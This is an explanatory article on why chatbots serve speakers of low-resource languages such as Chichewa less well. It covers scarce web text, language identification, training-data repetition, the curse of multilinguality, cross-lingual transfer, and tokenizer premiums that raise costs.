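# Multilingual instruction tuning and equal access to AI for speakers of low-resource languages

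## What makes a language low-resource, and how does a chatbot learn one?

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for a computer to learn from, however many people speak it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which acquire nearly all their abilities from text, and most of that text is in a few languages. Speakers of other languages have tended to get weaker answers and pay more per request. Multilingual instruction tuning, a stage of training that uses example requests and answers in several languages, is one of the main attempts to fix this.

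Chichewa, a Bantu language of Malawi, is a useful example. English is an official language there, but fewer than 4% of Malawians speak it, according to *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of how to add languages to existing models. Suppose a Malawian farmer opens a chatbot and types *Kodi ndibzale chimanga liti?*, "When should I plant maize?"

### From a question in Chichewa to an answer

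Before the model can process the question, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. Models process and generate text as tokens, and companies charge by the token. Developers build the tokenizer's list of tokens from strings of characters that appear often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, "plant" will probably be one token, while *ndibzale*, which combines "I", "plant" and "should" in one word, may break into four or five. The token premium is the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number the same text needs in English. A high premium raises the price of the farmer's question even before the model starts to answer it.

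What the model can do with the tokens depends mostly on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers feed the model a huge body of text, most of it from the web, and at each position the model predicts the next token from the ones before. Its output is a probability for every token on the list. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the sum

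−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over the whole body of text. That text can be very large: Miranda, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality at the Edge*, a survey of 232 papers on models for poorer countries, cite an NVIDIA model with 20 trillion tokens of it. Every token carries the same weight in the sum. A language that supplies one token in fifty thousand therefore supplies one term in fifty thousand, unless the developers deliberately repeat its text.

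After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given the farmer's question, it might well produce a second question, as if completing a list. Instruction tuning teaches it to do what the user asks by training it further on pairs of requests and good answers. In multilingual instruction tuning, these pairs come in several languages. Preference tuning usually follows. People pick the better of two answers to the same request, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. Both stages use far less text than pretraining.

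Few of the pairs and comparisons are likely to be in Chichewa, and the Chichewa text in pretraining may include almost nothing about planting dates. The model can still give a useful reply through cross-lingual transfer, which means using what it learned in one language to respond in another. To answer the farmer, it may transfer both facts about maize from English text and the general behavior of answering questions. But when developers train a model of fixed size on more languages, its quality in each language falls because, as Miranda and colleagues explain, the languages share a limited capacity. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

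Developers have two other ways to support a neglected language. In continued pretraining, they give an existing model more next-token training on text in that language. In translate-test, they leave the model unchanged and use software to translate the farmer's question into English and the model's English answer back into Chichewa. Continued pretraining needs a fair amount of text, and translate-test needs a decent translation system, so the choice between them depends on how much text exists in the language.

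### Text, not speakers

For *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 research papers containing the term "low-resource". They found little agreement on what qualified a language as low-resource, and several interacting conditions behind the label. A language can lack text, annotated data, researchers, or computers. Text is the narrowest of these measures, but it is the one used directly in training.

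*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first widely used scheme for classifying languages by their resources. It sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes with sporting names, based on two counts. The first was the number of labelled datasets (collections that people have annotated for a particular task) in two large catalogues. The second was the number of Wikipedia pages, used as a stand-in for raw text.

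| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

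In Joshi and colleagues' scheme, the two lowest classes contain 97% of the languages and about two billion speakers. The researchers suspected that pretraining on raw text would widen the gap for languages in the lowest class, which had virtually no raw text. The scheme is dated, though. It counts every dataset as one unit regardless of size, and it relies on Wikipedia, which is a small part of what models now train on.

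In January 2026, Zamir and colleagues reclassified languages for the current kind of model. They counted the words in each language in FineWeb2, a cleaned and deduplicated collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages. Languages with up to 5 million words, or about fifty novels, are extreme-low-resource. Those with up to 2 billion are low-resource, those with up to 100 billion are mid-resource, and those with more are high-resource. Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, is extreme-low-resource, while Chichewa and Māori are low-resource.

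The tiers also guide the choice of method. The Microsoft team consider direct training infeasible for the lowest tier and fall back on translate-test. For the next tier, they use continued pretraining as part of a longer recipe. They call the boundaries indicative, and word counts are another reason to treat them with caution, because the amount a word expresses varies between languages. Inuktitut can express in one long word what takes a sentence in English, so a word count somewhat understates how much Inuktitut text there is. Correcting for this would hardly change the tier of a language with only fifty novels' worth of text, but it could matter for a language near a boundary.

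The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's resource tier. Icelandic has a few hundred thousand speakers and a strong presence on the web. Saraiki, a language of Pakistan, has millions of speakers but very little text, by Zamir and colleagues' count.

### How the web divides

Most public training collections, including FineWeb2, start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. Common Crawl says its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of the archive with its share of the world's speakers. The last column below shows the ratio of the two.

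| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

None of these eight is low-resource. Even Arabic, at the bottom, has some fifteen million pages in a crawl of that size. The steep drop comes further down. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, reproduces Common Crawl's shares for August 2026: Gujarati, with around 65 million native speakers, has 0.0127% of pages, and Amharic, with around 35 million, has 0.0046%. In a crawl the size of October's, that is roughly 270,000 pages for Gujarati and 100,000 for Amharic,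 against some 900 million for English. (The 1.7 billion in the title is much shakier than the shares, because the report shows speaker counts for only seven of the 122 language codes behind it.)

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, which excludes English. Russian alone makes up 13.3%. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and 53 of them have a Wikipedia.

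Wealth partly explains the pattern. In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler plotted languages by number of speakers and number of web addresses. English had nearly half the addresses. The languages of rich countries had extensive coverage, while languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries had less, even when they had hundreds of millions of speakers.

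Estimates of how much of the web is in English depend on what is counted. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English on 49.5% of websites in August. *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026), from the internet language observatory OBDILCI, puts it at only 22% of pages on the million most visited sites, because its method accounts for sites that exist in several languages. If the lower figure is right, English makes up a much smaller share of the web than of the archives made from it. Common Crawl acknowledges a bias towards English in its own data. The archive's shares matter more for training than the web's true ones, since a model cannot learn from a page that no crawler fetched. But the difference would mean that part of the shortage of text in other languages comes from how pages are collected, and better collection could reduce it.

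### Why the text is missing

Much of the text that could train a chatbot in a low-resource language was never written. Iceland's schools, courts and newspapers use Icelandic and produce text in it every day. Where the state and the schools work in another language, as they largely do for speakers of Saraiki, the textbooks, laws and forms that could be used for training are in that other language. Many languages are mainly spoken. Some have a script that is awkward to type on an ordinary phone, and their speakers may write in Latin letters or switch languages online.

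Internet access also affects how much text a language has online. Miranda and colleagues point to Papua New Guinea, Nigeria and Chad, which have a great many languages and some of the world's lowest internet use. Of the 21 countries with more than 100 living languages, 12 are low or lower-middle income. An entry-level smartphone in such regions can cost the poorest fifth of people up to 48% of their monthly income, so many potential writers of web text in these languages are not online.

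Some text in low-resource languages exists online but is lost when developers sort web pages by language. There are billions of pages, too many to sort by hand, so developers use language identification, software that guesses the language of a text. It is much less accurate on web text than on clean prose. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight common identifiers on web text in 109 languages, labelled by native speakers. It scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed text and false matches. GlotLID, which covers the most languages, scored 96.5 on a standard set of professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it supports. The two sets cover different languages, so messy text is not the only reason for the drop, but no identifier reached 80 on the web text.

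Language identifiers can make crude mistakes. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), the announcement of the test, cites an English reference to a Nigerian news article that was labelled as Dagbani, a language of Ghana. Errors like this hurt small languages most because the false pages can outnumber the real ones. If a language has 100,000 real pages in a crawl of 2.16 billion, and an identifier wrongly assigns one in ten thousand of the other pages to it, the language gains more than 200,000 false pages. About two thirds of the pages labelled as that language are then not in it.

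Better identifiers need training examples, and for many small languages these are mostly Bible translations and other religious writing. An identifier trained on scripture tends to find more scripture and miss the chat, trade and news that a chatbot would need. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues faced this circular problem when existing tools found so few documents in some volunteers' languages that those volunteers could label very little. The same weakness affects any count of words per language, including the one used for the four tiers.

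The farmer's question about maize leads to two larger ones, about what causes the language gap and what equal access means. Researchers measure the gap as the difference between a model's score in English and its score in another language on the same test. Missing text accounts for some of it. The rest may come from choices about tokenizers, training mixtures and tuning data, which developers could make differently. The farmer can open the same chatbot as someone in London, so the two already have equal access if access means permission to open a service. Effective access means being able to get real use from the service, and whether that is equal depends on the quality and price of the answer in Chichewa.

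## Why does scarce text make a model weaker in a language?

Every token counts equally in pretraining, so developers often repeat a low-resource language's text many times to give it more influence. Repetition helps up to a point and then does harm. That point depends on the model's size and the other text in the training data.

### Choosing how often each language appears

Developers rarely feed a model its text in the proportions in which they collected it. Instead, a program picks a language at random at each step and takes a passage in that language. Under the usual rule, the probability of picking a language is proportional to

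nᵃ

where n is the amount of text in the language and a is an exponent between 0 and 1. At a = 1, languages appear in proportion to their text. At a = 0, they all appear equally often.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of English text and 1 unit of Swahili, and trains for 1,001 units, long enough to go through all the text once. The last column lists some multilingual models from around 2020 that used each exponent.

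| Exponent a | Swahili's share of training | Passes through the Swahili text | Passes through the English text | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 8 | 0.99 | mBERT |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 31 | 0.97 | XLM |
| 0.3 | 11.2% | 112 | 0.89 | XLM-R, mT5 |
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 0.5 | |

With a sampling exponent of 0.3, English's share of the training falls by only a ninth, while Swahili's grows 112-fold. But the developer has no new Swahili text to add, so the model trains on the same text 112 times.

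*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) compared exponents for XLM-R, Facebook's 100-language model. Higher exponents gave better results in English and French, lower ones in Swahili and Urdu, and 0.3 was best overall. An exponent that suits the large languages can still be much too low for the smallest. In mC4, a web collection from Google, English has 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba, a Nigerian language with tens of millions of speakers. With an exponent of 0.3, a model trained on a trillion tokens would go through the smallest languages' text more than 100 times, according to *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023).

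### What repetition costs

Researchers track learning with the loss, the training sum averaged over the tokens of text the model has not seen. A lower loss means better predictions. A model overfits when it goes through the same text so often that it starts to memorise it and its loss on new text in that language rises. Chung and colleagues trained models of three sizes with heavy repetition and tracked their loss in Yoruba. The smallest showed no obvious overfitting, the middle one a little, and the largest a lot. In a longer run, even the smallest overfitted.

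UniMax, their remedy, caps how many times training repeats a language's text. It starts with the language that has the least text and gives each language in turn an equal share of the remaining training. If that share would take more passes through the language's text than the cap allows, the language gets only the capped amount, and the rest goes to languages with more text. With a cap of 4, Swahili in the example gets 4 units out of 1,001, or 0.4% of training. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) used a modified version with a cap of 6.

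Caps this low go back to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), a set of some 400 training runs. One model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that saw 178 billion different tokens once. Further passes added less and less, which the researchers described with the formula

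D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant R\* was estimated at about 15. The part in brackets never exceeds 1, so D′ never exceeds about 16U, which means that repeating a Swahili corpus can make it at most as useful as fresh text about 16 times its size.

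Even this formula is too optimistic, because it predicts that extra passes stop helping but never that they do harm. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens eventually got worse with more passes. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues therefore added a penalty for repetition. In its simplest form it is proportional to R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the model's size or halving the text doubles the penalty. Their measurements, all on English text, suggest that each extra pass does somewhat more damage than the last.

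In a multilingual model, though, only the scarce language repeats, while the English text is always new. For *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models at Apple, many of them on English plus an artificially small amount of German, French or Swahili. The best number of passes through the scarce text rose to between 15 and 20. Larger models overfitted sooner, but reached a lower loss before overfitting.

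Twenty passes over a language's 50 million tokens would supply only a billion tokens, or 0.005% of a modern training run of 20 trillion. Twenty may also be too many for a large model, since Sedova and colleagues found that the best number of passes fell as models grew, and they tested none above 805 million parameters. According to *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), larger models do not overfit sooner if the scarce data grows in step with the model, but a low-resource language's data grows only if somebody collects or writes more.

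### The curse of multilinguality

Repeating the same text during training would limit a model trained only on Swahili. In practice, the model also learns many other languages, which can improve its Swahili or leave less capacity for it.

Conneau and colleagues coined the term "curse of multilinguality" after seeing both effects. They pretrained models of one size on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages and tested whether the models could tell if one sentence followed from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved accuracy, especially in low-resource languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language, and the average dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. Widening the 30-language model brought its accuracy back to that of the 7-language model, which suggested that it had been too small for that many languages.

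In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) pretrained over 10,000 small models covering 252 languages and measured both effects as equivalent gains or losses of text in the language itself. For a language with a million tokens, adding text in ten similar languages helped as much as having up to 33% more text in the language itself, while the gain from ten dissimilar languages was equivalent to 22% more. For a language with a billion tokens, adding a billion tokens of other languages hurt as much as removing 63% of its text, even in the largest models. They concluded that training on very many languages at once might not be the best choice for any of them. But their largest models had 45 million parameters, tiny even for 2023, and the harm shrank as the models grew.

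The best current measurements come from *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google, MIT and two other American universities. It has 774 training runs, models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and more than 400 training languages. The loss in a typical language followed the law

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in that language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the cost of a model that is too small, and the third is the cost of too little text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the runs.

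The exponents φ and ψ describe what happens as languages are added. Longpre and colleagues estimate φ at 0.11. Because it is positive, each added language has the same effect as making the model slightly smaller, which is the curse of multilinguality. They estimate ψ at −0.04, which is negative because the languages help one another, so each needs slightly less text of its own.

To go from K languages to 4K without making the model worse in any of them, a developer needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much training text in total. Each language then has 32% less text than before. Training computation grows with parameters times tokens, so it rises by a factor of about 3.8, compared with a factor of 4 for training four separate models on K languages each. On these figures, the curse of multilinguality is mild, and a company can overcome it by paying for more computation.

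That conclusion depends on two simplifications. The researchers gave every language an equal share of training and left repetition out of this law. The law therefore assumes that a developer who needs more text in a new language can get it. This is true for French, but for Chichewa the developer's money would buy computing power and more passes through the same pages rather than new text.

### Which languages help which

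Longpre and colleagues also built a table of how much 38 languages help one another. Each score compares a model trained only on a target language with one trained half on that language and half on a source language. It depends on how many tokens the mixed model needs to match the loss that the target-only model reached after 42 billion tokens. If the mixed model needs 84 billion, it has seen the same amount of target-language text, so the source text made no difference and the score is 0. If it needs only 42 billion, the source text was as useful as text in the target language, and the score is 1. A negative score means the source text interfered with learning the target language. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the others from other training data.

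Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese help one another, as do Indonesian and Malay. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main table, ahead of French with 16. Between languages that didn't share a family and script, the help often went only one way. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner language.

A shared script mattered more than a shared language family. Language pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. Chang and colleagues had found that similar grammar mattered most and shared vocabulary added little. The ATLAS models behind the table were more than 40 times larger and used a different tokenizer design, and either difference could explain the disagreement. If script matters most, Chichewa is better placed than Amharic because it uses the Latin alphabet.

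Those negative averages come from a score that counts training time, so they don't show whether mixing languages helps when text is scarce, as it is for a low-resource language. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) tested that situation with about 1,000 runs. They limited Arabic to 200 million unique tokens and trained models with and without English. Adding English lowered the Arabic loss as much as having two to three times the Arabic text would have. On school science questions in Arabic, adding English helped as much as having 2 to 13 times the Arabic text, with the largest gains in the largest models.

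The benefit is bigger on the questions than on the loss because the English text both dilutes the repeated Arabic, which prevents memorisation, and contains science that the 200 million Arabic tokens do not. The best share of Arabic in the mix was 33% for a model with 380 million parameters and 10% for one with 1.43 billion. So a developer with little Arabic text may get the best Arabic model by training mostly on English.

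### How transfer works inside a model

To use science it learned in English when working in Arabic, a model has to connect the two languages internally. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its representation, and updates the list in a series of layers. If *chimanga* and "maize" have similar representations by the middle layers, what the later layers have learned to do with "maize" will also work for *chimanga*. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Veitsman, Liu and Schütze, 2026) reviews earlier research, which found that languages share one space of representations and overlap more in deeper layers and when they are related. Tokens that occur in several languages, such as names and numbers, may help hold this space together.

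In many models the shared space lies closer to English than to other languages. The logit lens converts the representation in a middle layer directly into tokens, as if the model had to answer at that point. Chris Wendler and colleagues applied it to Meta's Llama 2 models in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), using prompts in other languages that had a single correct next word. The middle layers already represented the right idea, but they gave its English word a higher probability than the word in the prompt's language. The word in the prompt's language became more probable only in the last layers. This does not prove that the model translates into English and back, because the middle representation may be an abstract concept that lies nearest to an English word since most of the training text was English.

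Some parts of a model also seem to serve only one language. Attention heads are small units that move information between tokens. In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) switched them off one at a time in an 8-billion-parameter model. Some heads mattered only for questions in English, some only for the same questions in Hindi, and some for both. With 500 questions per language and hundreds of heads, a few of these differences could be due to chance.

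This explains why a model can give a fact in English but not in Chichewa. To answer the farmer, it has to connect *chimanga* to the concept of maize, retrieve the planting date, and then put the date into Chichewa. A model trained on little Chichewa text has weak connections for the first and last steps. A fact may also be tied to the English phrases in which the model saw it, so that the model doesn't retrieve it when asked in Chichewa. In *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), Jirui Qi and colleagues found that larger models got more facts right in most languages but were no more consistent between languages. When they inserted new facts in English, the facts carried over only to languages in which the model's answers already agreed well with its English ones. Those models are old and small by now, so the finding may not hold for current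 ones.

One possible remedy is to train a model to represent sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages. Veitsman and colleagues tried this with the 270-million-parameter version of XLM-R, using up to 100,000 pairs of translated sentences, for example in English and Kazakh. They then trained it on two tasks in English, labelling parts of speech and sorting sentences by topic, and tested it in nine other languages.

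The representations generally moved closer together, but when the researchers then trained the whole model on a task, accuracy changed by no more than about four percentage points in either direction. Results varied more when they trained only the final layer. Topic accuracy rose from 72% to as much as 87% with sentence-level alignment, and fell to 52% in one case that aligned only individual tokens. Even 87% was no better than the 88% that the original model reached when they trained all of it.

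The researchers' explanation is that the two kinds of training often push the parameters in unrelated directions. Sorting sentences by topic depends on meaning, which translations share, while labelling parts of speech depends on details of word order and form that alignment can blur. XLM-R classifies text and cannot hold a conversation, so the experiment does not show what would happen in a chatbot. It does show that similar representations of two languages are weak evidence that a model will perform similarly in both.

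### What a larger model repairs

A model learns a language's grammar mostly from text in that language, so grammar tests can show the limits of transfer. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested six families of open models on 101 languages. Each test item is a pair of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "the points system acts" and "the points system act". A model passes an item if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows average scores for the largest model in each family, before and after post-training, which includes instruction tuning and preference tuning.

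| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | After pretraining only | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |

The scores rise steadily with the amount of text. Post-training, which uses mostly high-resource languages, lowers the score of every tier by about three or four points. Based on the tier averages, that is about 18% of the lowest tier's margin over guessing and about 7% of the highest tier's. Even among sentence pairs on which the pretrained models had been equally confident, the odds of losing a correct answer were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the lowest tier than in the highest.

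The test covers only agreement, mainly between subjects and verbs, and its lowest tier includes extinct languages such as Gothic, which chatbot users don't need. Common Crawl is also a stand-in for the models' real training data, which their developers have not released. Models did somewhat better in low-resource languages after a short introductory sentence in the language, so the raw scores understate their ability, but this could hardly account for a difference of more than 30 points.

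Model size made surprisingly little difference in the lowest tier. Before post-training, Cohere's TinyAya, with 3.35 billion parameters, scored 62.1% there, and Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion, scored 68.6%. In the next tier, which includes Gujarati and Welsh, they scored 74.1% and 88.2%. The models differ in more than size, but the pattern is what one would expect if a larger model needs a certain amount of text before its extra parameters help.

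In the Apple experiments with Arabic, extra parameters helped little until the model had new material to learn from. Jeha and colleagues first changed only the size of their Arabic-only model, enlarging it almost tenfold from 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the science questions rose from 29.7% to 31.1%, where guessing gives 25%. Adding English text under the same training settings raised the largest model's score by 6.3 points.

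A larger model has room for more languages, so they crowd each other less. It also makes better use of English text when it answers in Arabic. Facts and skills from English text can reach a low-resource language this way, so the largest commercial models plausibly do far better than the small models in these experiments. None of the controlled runs here used a model larger than about 9 billion parameters.

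Scale helps much less with what is found only in the language itself. A Chichewa verb takes a prefix that depends on the noun class of its subject, and English text does not contain that pattern. Related Bantu languages have similar prefixes and could help, but most of them are short of text too. Scale also helps less with local names of pests and advice that farmers pass on by word of mouth. The maize question is easier because planting dates for Malawi have probably appeared in English. The model mainly needs enough Chichewa to understand the question and phrase the answer.

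## Why does the same request cost more in some languages?

A language that is rare in the text used to build a tokenizer gets few tokens of its own, so the same request takes more tokens in that language than in English.

### How a tokenizer gets its tokens

Most developers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Suppose the sample text contains the English word "maize" ten times and its Chichewa equivalent, *chimanga*, once. When pairs are equally frequent, the program joins the leftmost one first.

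| Merge | Times the pair occurs | English word | Chichewa word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | m · a · i · z · e | c · h · i · m · a · n · g · a |
| m + a | 11 | ma · i · z · e | c · h · i · ma · n · g · a |
| ma + i | 10 | mai · z · e | c · h · i · ma · n · g · a |
| mai + z | 10 | maiz · e | c · h · i · ma · n · g · a |
| maiz + e | 10 | maize | c · h · i · ma · n · g · a |

After four merges, "maize" is one token, while *chimanga* is still seven. Only one of those merges, "ma", shortened the Chichewa word, because both words contain it. Six more merges would make *chimanga* a single token, but the developer could use them for English words instead. If the list fills up before those six are added, the model will always read and write *chimanga* as seven tokens.

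Real tokenizers usually start from bytes, the basic units of computer storage, instead of letters. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, while a letter in most Indian scripts takes three. If the sample contains hardly any text in one of these scripts, a single letter can take up to three tokens.

### Measuring the premium

To measure a language's token premium, researchers take the same text in that language and in English, then divide the first token count by the second. If the premium is 2 and the price per token is the same, a request and its answer cost twice as much as in English. The answer also takes about twice as long to appear, because the model generates one token at a time. Only half as much text fits in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including the conversation so far. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel,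 2026) reports a premium of 1.56 for programming lessons in Bengali. At that premium, a window of 128,000 tokens holds only as much text as about 82,000 tokens would in English.

Some studies compare tokens per word instead, which can be misleading. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) did this for o200k, the tokenizer OpenAI has used since GPT-4o in 2024, and found that Zulu needed 2.26 times as many tokens per word as English, and Yoruba 1.85 times. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) counted o200k tokens in whole translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and found that Zulu needed 1.62 times as many as English, and Yoruba 3.14 times. The order reverses because Zulu often expresses in one long word what Yoruba expresses in several short ones. Users pay for the whole message, so the second method is the right one for comparing costs. Chichewa is related to Zulu and also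 builds long words, so the farmer's question about maize probably costs about one and a half times as much as the English version.

### From 2023 to 2026

Two papers brought the problem to wide attention. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, and that large differences remained even in tokenizers designed for many languages. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, examined the price and usefulness of ChatGPT in 22 languages and found that a user writing in Telugu paid about five times as much as one writing in English. ChatGPT usually did better when the prompt included solved examples, but its context window held only 4,096 tokens. On a news summary task, most test items in Telugu and Amharic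 left no room for even one example. Context windows are now far larger, so this limitation has mostly disappeared.

Premiums have also fallen. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured nine tokenizers on 2,009 parallel sentences in Indian languages. The table shows some of the premiums.

| Language | GPT-4 (2023) | DeepSeek-V3 | o200k | Sarvam-30B and 105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
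| Hindi | 4.78 | 2.81 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 2.03 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 3.00 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 3.07 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 4.48 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Meitei | 6.82 | 3.27 | 3.07 | 2.50 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.58 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 6.44 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

When OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the premium fell by two thirds for Hindi but did not fall for Santali, which has its own script, Ol Chiki. The tokenizer from the Indian company Sarvam keeps the premium at or below 2.50 for all 25 combinations of language and script in the study. So Odia's high premium on o200k comes mostly from how OpenAI built the tokenizer, not from the language itself.

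Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters, and this used to save a lot of tokens. With GPT-4's tokenizer, South Asian texts in Latin letters needed 25% to 53% of the tokens they needed in their own scripts. With o200k, the two token counts are within about 10% of each other for most of these languages. With Sarvam's newer tokenizer, writing in Latin letters usually takes more tokens than writing in the language's own script.

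Languages with plenty of text have premiums too. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) compared seven tokenizers from widely used models and found that French needed 31% to 58% more tokens than English, partly because the French translations had 18% more characters. Chinese ranged from 5% fewer tokens than English to 40% more. The choice of tokenizer mattered most for languages such as Khmer, which had a premium of 2.4 with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer and 14.3 with Mistral's.

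### What a support bot costs

Arimbur and colleagues estimated the bill for an imaginary customer support bot with 100,000 chats a month. They assumed each chat would use 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English, or 80 million and 40 million tokens a month. At GPT-4o's list prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the English bot costs $600 a month, or 56,640 rupees. They multiplied this cost by their premium for each language to estimate the bill in other languages. The table gives monthly costs in thousands of rupees, at prices from November 5, 2026.

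| Language | Sarvam 105B | DeepSeek Flash | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.6 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 56.6 |
| Hindi | 4.7 | 19.1 | 14.9 | 89.1 |
| Marathi | 5.0 | 20.4 | 17.1 | 102.8 |
| Odia | 5.1 | 37.9 | 47.3 | 283.6 |

This calculation assumes that the bot replies in the customer's language and that premiums measured on formal, Wikipedia-style sentences also apply to support chats. It leaves out discounts and any fixed English instructions that a company might put before every chat. Those instructions would cost the same whatever the customer's language, so including them would narrow the percentage gap.

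Price differences between models can be larger than the premium. The English bot costs 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B, and even the Odia bot on Sarvam 105B costs less than a tenth as much as the English one on GPT-4o. A company that can choose between models may therefore save more by switching models than by serving its customers in English. But the estimate doesn't measure the quality of the answers, and a company that needs a particular model still pays that model's premium.

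Prices per token are also hard to compare between companies, because tokens differ in size. Serval counted 84,000 tokens in a set of English news texts with Anthropic's current Claude tokenizer, and 52,000 to 54,000 with the other companies' tokenizers. With Claude's tokenizer, French needed 1.45 times as many tokens as English, which is a typical ratio, but both languages needed far more tokens than with the others.

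### Long sessions

The gap in tokens grows quickly when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the software often resends the whole history at every turn. Serval simulated a session that adds 5,000 tokens of English content per turn, or 7,050 tokens for the same content in French, 1.41 times as many. The French session has sent about 113,000 more tokens than the English one after 10 turns, and about 430,000 more after 20. Doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the gap, although the ratio stays at 1.41.

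The ratio of French to English costs can rise if long prompts cost more per token. Google charged $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro on prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 on longer ones. The French prompts pass 200,000 tokens at turn 29 and the English ones at turn 41. From turn 29 to turn 40, input in French costs 2.8 times as much as in English. By turn 40, the French user has paid about $17.40 for input and the English user $8.20, a surcharge of 112%. The surcharge falls to 51% by turn 80 because both users pay the higher rate from turn 41.

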